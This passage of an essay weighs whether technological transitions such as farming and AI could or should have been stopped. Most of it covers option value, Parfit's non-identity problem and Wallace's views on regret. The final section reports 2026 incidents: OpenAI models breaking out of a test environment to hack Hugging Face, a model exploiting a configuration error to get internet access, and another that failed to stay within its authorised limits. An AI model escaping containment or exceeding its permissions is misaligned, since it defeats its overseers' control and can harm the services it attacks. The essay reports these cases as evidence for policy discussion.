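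Now suppose people can undo the bad outcome, so that the total loss is 2, including any harm done in the meantime. Going ahead now is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2, which is slightly better than waiting.

| Choice | If the technology is good (60%) | If it is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now, with no way back | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Wait, then decide | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Go ahead now, and undo it if bad | 10 | −2 | 5.2 |
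| Ban it for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, waiting is better when *c* is less than *pL*, where *p* is the chance of a bad outcome, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the loss from waiting. If the government can't undo the outcome, *pL* is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so it should be willing to accept a loss of up to 3.2 to find out whether the outcome will be bad. If it can undo the outcome, *pL* is only 0.8, so waiting isn't worth a loss of 1.

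This partly answers Collingridge's dilemma. A government may have good reason to pause a technology before it knows that the technology is harmful, as long as it knows that the technology might be harmful and would be hard to give up. Collingridge's signs of inflexibility, such as large units and dedicated infrastructure, are often visible at the planning stage. So a government can have a reason to stop a technology while it still has the chance, though usually this is a reason to delay the technology rather than ban it permanently.

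But waiting helps only if people learn something from it. Suppose there is a chance *q* that waiting a year reveals the answer, and that the government will go ahead if it learns nothing. Waiting is then worth 1.8 + 3.2*q*, which is more than 2.8 only if *q* is above about 31%. If a technology's effects appear only when people use it, a year of doing nothing may teach them very little, and a small trial that is easy to end would be better. The government must also be able to say no at the end of the year. If a neighbouring country has built the technology by then, waiting may not keep the choice open.

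### The people who go without

Stopping a technology, even for a few years, can also do irreversible harm. In January 1922 doctors in Toronto gave insulin to a diabetic patient for the first time. Until then, children with what we now call type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two of diagnosis. If the authorities had insisted on five years of further study, most of the children who had the disease in 1922 would have died before the study ended.

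The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody will have that oil when they otherwise would have. Some irreversible harm may occur whatever people choose, so calling a harm irreversible isn't enough to show that people should prevent it.

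Sunstein thinks environmentalists have two more specific ideas in mind. One is option value, which can justify an "irreversibility premium", or extra spending on precautions that keep choices open. He considers climate change the best example, because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The other is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from anything people might get in return. People misunderstand such a loss if they treat it as equivalent to a sum of money, though it isn't infinitely bad.

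Both ideas can count for or against stopping. A child's death differs in kind from a financial loss whether a technology caused it or could have prevented it. Option value also depends on how much harm the delay does. If people died without the technology and that harm counted as 4 in the earlier example, waiting would be worth only 6 − 4 = 2, and going ahead, worth 2.8, would be better.

A ban preserves the choice only if someone can lift it later. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes the precaution as giving something up to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. But a long freeze, like nuclear disarmament, may become hard to reverse as skills fade and attitudes change. That is welcome if the technology is dangerous, but a disadvantage of the ban if it would have turned out to be safe.

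Still, the risks of going ahead and of stopping aren't always equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* criticizes opponents of precaution for treating them as equal. It argues that saving energy could make many offshore oil wells unnecessary, avoiding a risk of catastrophe without creating any appreciable new risk. That may be too simple even for oil, but the general criticism is fair. Keeping lead out of petrol in 1926 would have made fuel somewhat more expensive, whereas withholding insulin in 1922 until its long-term effects were clear would have killed the patients.

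## Can people shaped by a transition judge that it should not have happened?

Everyone who judges farming today grew up on farmed food and has ancestors who would never have met in a world of foragers. People judging any old transition are in a similar position. Perhaps they can't sincerely wish it had never happened, because then they wouldn't exist. Or perhaps they judge it by standards they learned from it, in which case their approval proves little.

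### The case against farming

The American scientist Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming a catastrophe in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987) and blamed it for inequality, disease and despotism. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari called it history's biggest fraud in his book *Sapiens*. In an interview (Michigan Public, *We Went From Hunter-Gatherers To Space Explorers, But Are We Happier?*, 2015), he credited the phrase to Diamond and said that farming made humankind far more powerful, but that the average peasant worked harder and ate worse than a forager.

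Diamond's main evidence came from skeletons. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists excavated about 800 skeletons dating from before and after the local people took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150.

| Measure | Foragers | Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Men's average height, Greece and Turkey | 175 cm | 160 cm by 3000 BC |
| Women's average height, Greece and Turkey | 165 cm | 152 cm by 3000 BC |
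| Life expectancy at birth, Dickson Mounds | About 26 years | 19 years |

Compared with the foragers before them, the Dickson Mounds farmers also had nearly 50% more tooth enamel defects, a sign of childhood malnutrition. Signs of anaemia were four times as common, and bone lesions from infection were three times as common.

Later research supports much of this. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations from several continents, although in some regions height held steady or rose. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and described stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

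It is less certain how much of the lost height was due to farming. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that in many regions people were getting smaller before they began to farm. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict height, and found that European foragers had genes for tallness and that predicted height fell sharply when farming arrived. Part of the loss may therefore have come from a change in who lived in Europe rather than from poorer diets. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by comparing the bones of 167 ancient Europeans with their genes. They found that early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than their genes predicted, relative to the people before them. That still suggests poorer health, but the loss is much smaller than the 15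 cm in Diamond's figures for Greek and Turkish men.

Even if early farmers did become shorter, they were not necessarily ill. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that their bodies may have put less energy into growth and more into fighting infection or having children.

The average age at death in a cemetery can also be a misleading measure of life expectancy. Suppose half the people in a village die at 2 and the other half at 50. If the number of births stays constant, the average age at death is 26. If births grow by 1% a year, more people die at 2 than at 50 in any given year, because the 50-year-olds were born when there were fewer births. The average age at death falls to about 20, although nobody's chances of survival have changed. Few early farming populations kept growing that fast, so this probably doesn't explain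 the whole difference at Dickson Mounds, but it could explain some of it. Bone lesions are ambiguous as well. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a person has to survive a disease for some time before it marks the skeleton, so bones without lesions may belong to people who died quickly.

The evidence on infection has become stronger. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched for pathogens in DNA from 1,313 people who lived over a span of 37,000 years. They detected diseases that people catch from animals only from about 6,500 years ago, with a peak about 5,000 years ago, when keeping livestock was widespread. That was thousands of years after people in western Asia first planted crops, so herding may have contributed more to infection than growing crops did. Foragers had infections too, and one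 who lived more than 11,000 years ago probably carried the bacterium that causes diphtheria.

Early farmers in many places probably had worse health than the foragers before them, though by less than Diamond's figures suggest. It doesn't follow that farming was a mistake. Freethought Blogs' *Agriculture was a mistake* (2016) objects that Diamond never defines "mistake". It also objects that seven billion people would not exist without farming, which skeletal evidence can't answer.

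### People who would not have been born

Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit asked how many of us could truthfully claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Farming began some ten thousand years ago, so there must be nobody alive today who would have been born without it.

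If that is right, farming has not made anyone now alive worse off, because without it they would not have been born. Someone who thinks an event can be bad only if it is bad for somebody may conclude that farming harmed only its first few generations, as long as the people born later had lives worth living. Parfit called the underlying difficulty the non-identity problem.

Parfit thought we should reject the assumption that a bad event must be bad for somebody. Suppose a country can use up its resources or conserve them, and that different people will be born depending on which it does. If it uses them up, the people born two centuries later will have much harder lives than those who would have been born otherwise. No individual can complain of being worse off, yet the country seems to have made a bad choice. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live either way, the worse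 outcome is the one in which the people who live have a lower quality of life.

Farming, however, greatly increased the number of people. Diamond quotes the anthropologist Mark Cohen as saying that people who switched to farming "traded quality for quantity". Suppose a region could support either 100 foragers, whose lives are worth 10 each, or 10,000 farmers, whose lives are worth 4 each.

| | People | Average value of a life | Total value |
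|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Farming | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |

Farming made the world much better if we add up the value of all the lives, and much worse if we take the average. Both methods have implications that most people find hard to accept. Adding up the value implies that a very large population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Averaging implies that it can be bad to add a happy person if everyone else is happier. Parfit never found a theory that satisfied him. Two people can therefore agree about all the skeletal evidence and still disagree about whether farming made the world better.

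### Can people regret what they owe their lives to?

Futility Closet's *The Apology Paradox* (2019) describes a related puzzle that the philosopher Janna Thompson raised in 2000. Suppose a man wants to apologise because his ancestors stole land. To apologise sincerely, he must regret the theft, which seems to mean wishing it had not happened. But without the theft, history would have gone differently, and he would probably never have been born. If he is glad to be alive, it is hard to see how he can sincerely apologise.

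In Thompson's solution, people regret owing their existence to an injustice and would prefer a possible world in which they existed without it. Someone today could likewise wish that people like her had come into existence without thousands of years of malnourished farmers, and still be glad to be alive. But she regrets the connection between farming and her own life, which leaves open whether the villagers should have farmed. The descendants of people who lost their land might also want an apology for the theft itself.

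Levy (2002), in *The apology paradox and the non-identity problem*, sees Thompson's paradox as Parfit's problem viewed in retrospect. Parfit considers people whose choices will determine who is born, while Thompson considers people who exist because of past choices. Levy argues that we evaluate from a particular point in time, and that the paradoxes appear only when we try to judge from two points at once. None of us existed when the first farmers planted their crops, so they would have deprived no one of anything by not bringing us about. Now that we exist, we can reasonably be glad of it.

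This explains how both attitudes can be reasonable, but not which of them matters when we ask whether a transition should have been stopped. The earlier point of view seems to be the right one, because "should have" is about what people had reason to do at the time. As a defender of farming could point out, the villagers also had reason to care about whoever would live later. But that was a reason to consider how good future lives would be, not to favour the particular people who turned out to live them.

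### Wallace's young mother and Williams's Gauguin

The American philosopher R. Jay Wallace examined regret and affirmation in *The View from Here* (2013). His summary of the book, *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016), defines all-in regret as a preference, everything considered, that a past event had not happened. It resembles an intention, because a person who has it would change the past if she could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, that things should not have been otherwise. Nobody can have both towards the same event at once.

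Wallace's central example comes from Parfit. A girl of 14 decides to have a child, though she can't yet look after one properly and would do better to wait. She should not have done it, but she comes to love the child. She would never have had this child if she had waited, so she can't wish on balance that she had decided differently.

Wallace explains this by what he calls the affirmation dynamic. People who intend an end are committed to the means they know to be necessary for it. Similarly, a mother who wholeheartedly affirms her child's existence is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it, including her own bad decision. But someone can be glad that a firefighter rescued her children and still wish there had never been a fire. Wallace calls this gladness conditional affirmation, because it takes the fire as given. He thinks love for a person is normally unconditional, as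 is attachment to the projects that give a life its meaning.

The example of a project comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. He imagined a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who abandons his wife and children to paint in the South Seas, without knowing whether he will succeed. On Wallace's reading, Williams thought that if Gauguin succeeds, he will be unable to regret leaving, because his life's work depended on it, and that this justifies his decision in retrospect.

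Wallace agrees that the successful Gauguin can't regret his decision in the all-in sense, but denies that this makes the decision justified. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, gives a simpler case. A friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss crashes, killing everyone on board. Your friend still should have kept his promise, even though you can't wish that he had.

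The alternatives are hard to defend. Jones (2017) points out in *Regret and Affirmation* that if the mother's later love justified her decision, either her love changed the moral status of something that had already happened, or the decision was justified all along. Even the second option, which may seem easier to accept, implies that Gauguin had a justification nobody could have known about when he left. It also means giving up the natural thought that the girl had most reason to wait.

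This largely answers the objection that people who owe their existence to farming can't condemn it. They can believe that history would have gone better without them and still not want it to have gone that way. Even if Wallace is right that nobody who loves a living person can wish on balance that farming had never begun, their preference doesn't show that farming was a good idea, just as the mother's love for her child doesn't show that she was right to conceive at 14. Similarly, a father might prefer that his own son survived a shipwreck instead of five strangers, while accepting that five deaths are worse than one.

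### How far back does love reach?

Wallace himself draws a much darker conclusion, which he calls the "bourgeois predicament". He argues that many comfortable people have projects that depend on great inequality. His example is his own profession, philosophy, because he doubts that research universities as we know them would survive a serious effort to end global injustice. A philosopher who affirms her work is therefore committed to affirming the injustice it depends on, even though she can't regard that injustice as worth affirming.

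Distant disasters raise the same difficulty. If two of your ancestors met in a refugee camp, loving your sister commits you to affirming the war that sent them there. We seldom know which disasters the people we love owe their existence to, so Wallace thinks we may be committed to affirming any of them. Jones notes that for her this would include the Irish famine and the wars over Māori land.

She doubts that love requires this. Loving someone gives you reason to be glad that they exist, but it doesn't oblige you to judge all of history by its effect on them. You could love your sister as much as you should and still take into account the million people who died in the famine, or regret the famine in some respects but not in others without reaching an overall verdict.

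In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) concedes that people can value things without taking a stand on the history behind them. He thinks this attitude suits works of art better than people, and asks whether we would want lovers who were undecided about whether we should have come into their lives. But someone can be certain that she is glad her husband exists and have no settled view about a famine in the history behind him. Wallace also admits that he has no argument that affirming everything conditionally would be incoherent, though he finds it humanly unrealistic. The affirmation dynamic therefore depends on how people tend to feel, and people seem to feel differently about a mother's decision and a war before she was born.

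Jimmy Lenman objects that the past event need not be strictly necessary for what a person now affirms. The young mother's child could have existed without the early pregnancy if, for example, doctors had frozen the embryo and implanted it years later. So she can affirm the child and deplore the timing. Wallace replies that she may wish for this, but should also ask what would actually have happened if she had waited. Realistically, no embryo would have been frozen and that child would not have existed. The same reply applies to Thompson's solution, because a world with the same eight billion people and no history of farming is possible in principle but would not realistically have come about.

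Nagel proposes a "statute of limitations" under which we can treat the distant past as given and limit our regret and affirmation to what came later. Wallace considers any cut-off arbitrary. That objection isn't decisive, because a limit can be reasonable even when its exact position is arbitrary, as with a legal age for driving. But Nagel's proposal would rule out regretting farming as well as affirming it.

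Another difficulty is what the successful Gauguin should feel. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that if his act was wrong overall, it seems to call for all-in regret, which his attachments supposedly make impossible. In a reply to Carla Bagnoli, Wallace says that Gauguin can feel pain at what he did to his family and wish that he could have painted without leaving them. That seems a reasonable description of how people feel about mixed events. We can likewise be sorry about the stunted children and the foragers whom farmers drove off their land, whatever we would choose about farming if we could choose again.

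### Standards that change with the technology

Gratitude for being alive may distort how people feel about a transition, and the transition may also have changed what they think is good. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others call this technomoral change. The contraceptive pill, a common example, made it easier to have sex without having children. This weakened one of the main practical arguments for confining sex to marriage, and many people came to see the old rules as wrong. A woman who calls the pill a liberation today may be judging it by moral views it helped to create, whereas her grandmother might have called it a disaster by the morality of 1950.

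In 2019 Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek extended Collingridge's dilemma to values. They argued that when a technology is new, people don't know how it will change the standards they will later judge it by. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a small camera and screen, and found people working out what privacy meant to them in response to the device. They suggest watching for such changes while a technology is still new, so that people can anticipate, to a modest extent, how their standards may change.

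Farming probably had larger effects of this kind. Farmers have to save seed to have a harvest the next year, so they have more reason to admire saving than foragers who share each day's catch. Fields and granaries also make ownership and inheritance more important. A society that has farmed for centuries may therefore look down on foragers as idle and careless about the future, and treat its own approval of hard work as evidence that farming was progress.

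Williams suggested a reason why such comparisons might be pointless. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he distinguished ways of life that a group could really adopt in its circumstances from those it could not. Nobody today can live as a medieval samurai, because the society in which that life made sense no longer exists. We can understand such a life, but Williams thought we need not ask whether it was right or wrong, a view he called the "relativism of distance". He did leave some room for asking whether past societies were just.

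For most of the world's eight billion people, foraging is just as remote, since the land could not feed them. On Williams's view, we may have no proper answer to whether it is better than the way we live. But the villagers who took up farming could have chosen either, so they did face the question, and a few people still do. Diamond quotes a Kalahari Bushman who was asked why he hadn't taken up farming and replied that there were plenty of mongongo nuts. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, those who farm more have less leisure time, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*. Such people can compare the two better than anyone who knows only one, though Diamond warns that modern foragers have lived beside farmers for so long that they may tell us little about life before farming.

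### Preferring whatever exists

People may also prefer the world they know just because they know it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this. If someone thinks raising some quantity would be bad, they would ask her whether lowering it would be bad too. If she thinks it would, she should explain why the present level is the best one. If she can't, she may have status quo bias.

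Their main example was human intelligence, but the idea can be adapted to the past. If nobody had ever taken up farming and the world now contained some thirteen million foragers, would they wish that their ancestors had farmed? If they would be glad that their ancestors did not, and we are glad that ours did, each population may just be favouring its own history.

Suppose foraging is really worth 6 to the person who lives by it and farming is worth 5, but everyone overrates the way of life they know by 2.

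| Who is judging | Foraging seems worth | Farming seems worth | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 8 | 5 | Foraging, by 3 |
| Farmers | 6 | 7 | Farming, by 1 |

Foragers prefer their own life more strongly than farmers prefer theirs, so comparing the two groups gives the right answer, which the farmers' preference alone would not. But the comparison works only if both groups are equally biased toward their own way of life, and nobody can survey people in a history that never happened.

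Bostrom and Ord also accept that there can be good reasons to keep things as they are, such as the expense and danger of changing them, so they offer a second test that removes those reasons. Suppose a crop disease spreads so slowly that populations shrink over three centuries without anyone starving, until everyone lives well by foraging. Then the disease disappears. Should people start farming again? Someone who says no, but also thinks we would be wrong to give up farming now, may be defending farming mainly because abandoning it would be so terrible, which does not show that starting it was wise.

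Some attachment to what exists may not be a bias. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things even when they could replace them with something slightly better. For example, we don't replace a friend when we meet someone more amusing. But this reason applies to any good thing that already exists, so it could also have given the villagers a reason to keep foraging.

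### Whose standards should count?

One response is to judge a transition by the standards of the people who lived before it, because they had to make the decision and the technology had not yet influenced their values. But earlier transitions had already shaped them. Even foragers inherited fire, stone tools and dogs, so every generation's values have been influenced by technology. People who lived before a transition also knew nothing of life after it, and some of their practices were terrible. Diamond notes that nomadic foragers spaced their children partly by infanticide. If earlier standards always took priority, slaveholders would decide whether abolition was a mistake.

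Giving priority to the standards people hold afterwards is no better, because a government could then justify any policy by drugging the water supply until everyone approved of it.

Whether people's approval of a transition is evidence in its favour depends on how their standards changed. Approval of the pill is some evidence if people came to it because they or their friends used the pill and found that their lives improved, but not if they would have come to approve whether or not their lives improved, as with the drugged water. Farming seems to involve both kinds of change. Farmers learned from experience that stored grain gets a village through a bad winter, but rulers and priests also had reasons to teach obedience and hard work to the people who fed them.

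People on both sides of a transition also share some standards. Foragers and farmers alike grieve when their children die. Sikora and colleagues write that until about 1850 at least a quarter of children died before their first birthday and about another quarter died before age 15. Estimates for recent foragers are similar. Today fewer than one child in twenty-five dies before age five. By this standard, farming did little good for most of its history, but modern medicine, which foragers could hardly have developed, has done a great deal of good.

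Any verdict on farming then depends partly on how far ahead we look. By a very rough estimate, 90 billion people were born between the beginning of farming and 1850, most of them into farming societies, and about 16 billion have been born since. To call farming a success, we have to accept that the gains of people born after 1850 can make up for the hardships of those born before, even though the people who suffered got nothing in return. Diamond left the question open and ended by asking whether people might yet achieve the blessings that farming seemed to promise.

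### When nobody is left to judge

Diamond thinks farming bands outgrew the bands that kept foraging, and then killed them or drove them onto land that farmers didn't want. The people with the strongest complaint against farming therefore left few descendants to make it. If a transition killed everyone, nobody would be left to say it should have been stopped.

Someone has to exist to make a judgement, but it is hard to see why anyone has to exist for it to be true. Suppose the last people in the world live on an island, and their doctor warns them that the well is poisoned. They drink from it anyway, and by morning everyone is dead. The evening before, it was true that they should not drink from the well. If it is not true in the morning that they should not have drunk from it, then their deaths have stopped their decision from being a mistake, and by the same reasoning a murderer who left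 no one alive would not have done wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything would be good or bad in a universe that never contained anyone. G. E. Moore thought in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. The islanders' case doesn't depend on whether he was right. If value comes from what people care about, it is enough that the islanders cared about staying alive. If it comes from how an informed and impartial observer would react, we can ask how such an observer would react even if none exists. The case is a problem only for a theory that makes the truth depend on what people actually say afterwards, and that theory would also excuse a tyrant who silenced all his critics.

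The existence problem doesn't arise here either, because nobody is left who owes their life to the transition or has adapted to it. Love or gratitude can't prevent regret when there is nobody alive to feel any of them.

Survivors' judgments are poor evidence of how risky a transition was. Suppose people on a hundred planets, with no contact between them, adopt a technology that has a 20% chance of killing everyone on their planet and otherwise makes life better. On about eighty planets, historians will record that the warnings were exaggerated and that their ancestors were right to go ahead. They would write the same histories if the technology had been perfectly safe. To discover that their ancestors took a one-in-five risk, the survivors would have to study the technology itself, or what people knew about it before they used it.

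## Can AI development still be stopped or reversed?

People who talk about stopping AI may want companies to stop training more capable models, to withdraw the models they have already made, or to help society end its dependence on them. Achieving one of these would not achieve the others. If every large training run ended tomorrow, people would still use today's chatbots. If a company switched off its best model, its customers could move to a rival's. If a country ended its dependence on AI, its neighbours might still be training more powerful models.

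Training new leading models would be easier to stop than the use of existing ones. Training takes a huge number of specialised chips, so few organisations can do it, while running a finished model takes far fewer. Dependence on AI would also be harder to stop, because it grows through the separate choices of millions of users who don't need anyone's permission.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

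In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they came to see its further development as unacceptably risky. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is not the Barnett of Mechanize, whose founders think full automation is inevitable. He assumes that states would ban training above a certain amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the limit useless. He lists 15 developments that would make this harder and rates how reversible each one is.

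| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that weaken limits on training; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can keep itself running without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread over many sites; failure of research restrictions; social dependence and public support; geopolitical change |
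| Reversible | Loss of trust in chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

More efficient training methods are in the top row because no government can withdraw a method once researchers know it. The computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the law forbids anything above 10²⁴. At the slower rate, developers could train that model within the limit after about four years, and at the faster rate after little more than one. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it might eventually have to cover ordinary computers.

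Losing track of existing chips is only "difficult" to reverse, because chips are physical objects that governments can look for. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world had 10 million AI chips and governments lost track of 1%, the missing 100,000 could be enough to train a leading model. Diplomatic or economic pressure might recover them if only a few states refused to cooperate.

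Barnett counts a state's refusal of inspections as reversible because the state can later accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet they accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START arms control treaties. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept similar monitoring of AI, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

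A reversible development can still do permanent damage. Barnett marks eight of his 15 developments as possible direct causes of a catastrophically dangerous model, and two of those eight are reversible. Two governments can settle a five-year dispute over inspections, but they cannot undo any AI training either did in the meantime.

These ratings are one author's judgements, supported by reasons rather than measurements. His institute favours a halt, which gives him a motive to present the chance for one as real and short-lived. The ratings also assume that governments want strong assurance that nobody is cheating. A government content to rely on liability law would have less to lose.

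Barnett also admits that nobody can identify the thresholds in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows, before a company trains a model, what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early to keep the choice open, an argument from option value. That is sensible if the early steps, such as keeping records of where chips are and requiring companies to report what their models can do, impose as little burden as he expects. But without knowing the thresholds, he can't show how quickly the option is disappearing, or that it still exists.

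### An agreement to stop training

The most detailed plan for a halt also comes from MIRI, and Peter Barnett co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support for his paper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it could be built safely, which might take decades.

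| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. Outside monitored sites, the coalition would also prohibit any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better methods would otherwise weaken the limits, the coalition would restrict some AI research as well. But people could still use existing models.

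The best reason to think a halt could work is that a handful of factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A few governments could therefore track nearly every new advanced chip, much as the Montreal Protocol could work through the few companies that made CFCs.

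The web page *Can a technology really be stopped?*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that governments already restrict many technologies and trades, from uranium enrichment to hairdressing. It adds that a ban on more advanced AI could leave ChatGPT alone. Stopping AI development therefore need not mean smashing existing machines, as the Erewhonians did. Uranium enrichment is a better precedent than hairdressing because it can give one country power over another.

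Rivalry is the main difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect that the two countries could bring in or suppress everyone else. They accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

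The START treaties are also a weaker precedent than they look. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. A single hidden AI project might matter a great deal, so inspectors would have to be much more thorough.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody gains by cheating if superintelligence kills everyone, including its makers. That is true, but governments would have to believe it. With the figures used earlier, where a technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −200 if it isn't, a government whose rivals had all stopped would then expect to gain by cheating only if it put the risk below about 4.8%. A government that put the risk at 10% would keep the agreement without inspectors, but one that put it at 2% would need to be inspected. An agreement therefore needs more verification when governments disagree more about the danger.

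The clearest past cases of restraint tended to share four conditions: a substitute existed, there were few producers, cheating was easy to detect, and a cheat had little to gain quickly. AI training meets some of these. Existing models are a partial substitute for better ones, and few organisations can train frontier models. Large data centres are hard to hide, but research is easier to keep secret. AI fits the last condition worst, because many people expect advanced AI to give its owner a large advantage quickly. I think a halt to training is still technically possible, but it would resemble nuclear arms control more than the phase-out of CFCs. People who say in 2026 that nobody can stop AI development are mostly predicting what governments would choose to do, rather than describing what they are able to do.

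### What the pauses of 2026 halted

OpenAI recently paused some of its own AI development. In July 2026 its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By the company's account, quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. OpenAI then resumed smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold. It wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

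In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration mistake and got limited internet access, and the company responded by halting the training of its most advanced models again. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Also in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

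Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had put off the first stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

So a company can halt even its most important training runs, and sometimes does so at considerable expense. Unlike the spread of farming, which nobody could call off, a training run has an owner who can end it. But both of OpenAI's pauses were meant to make it safe to continue, and together they lasted less than four weeks. When OpenAI shelved a release, it had already made the model and could still keep it.

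As in the earlier example of three laboratories, if one company pauses, it delays the most advanced AI by at most its lead over its rivals, unless they had been learning from its work.

Anthropic's decision to delay has not stopped its rivals. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amazon unveiled a new model called Ergo on 1 December, the day after Anthropic announced its delay. Amazon had presumably planned this long before, and nothing Anthropic decided could bind it. OpenAI's leaders wrote that week that shared safety standards were essential to keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

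Companies that agreed to pause together would also need a way to check on each other. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Yet he wants a law that would let the government block unsafe models, and suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A government that could enforce such a wait could enforce a longer one on the same companies. Peter Barnett similarly writes that slowing AI takes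 largely the same machinery as halting it. Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is therefore most plausible for other countries, which an American law would not bind.

### What governments were prepared to do

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump favours "self-policing" by the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Sanders repeated the demand on the Senate floor on 2 December.

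Their chances improved somewhat in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Those voters don't necessarily want a ban, and many Democrats may not either. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, Trump could veto it. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override him.

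The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about stopping its development. In September they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said they would continue to compete (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

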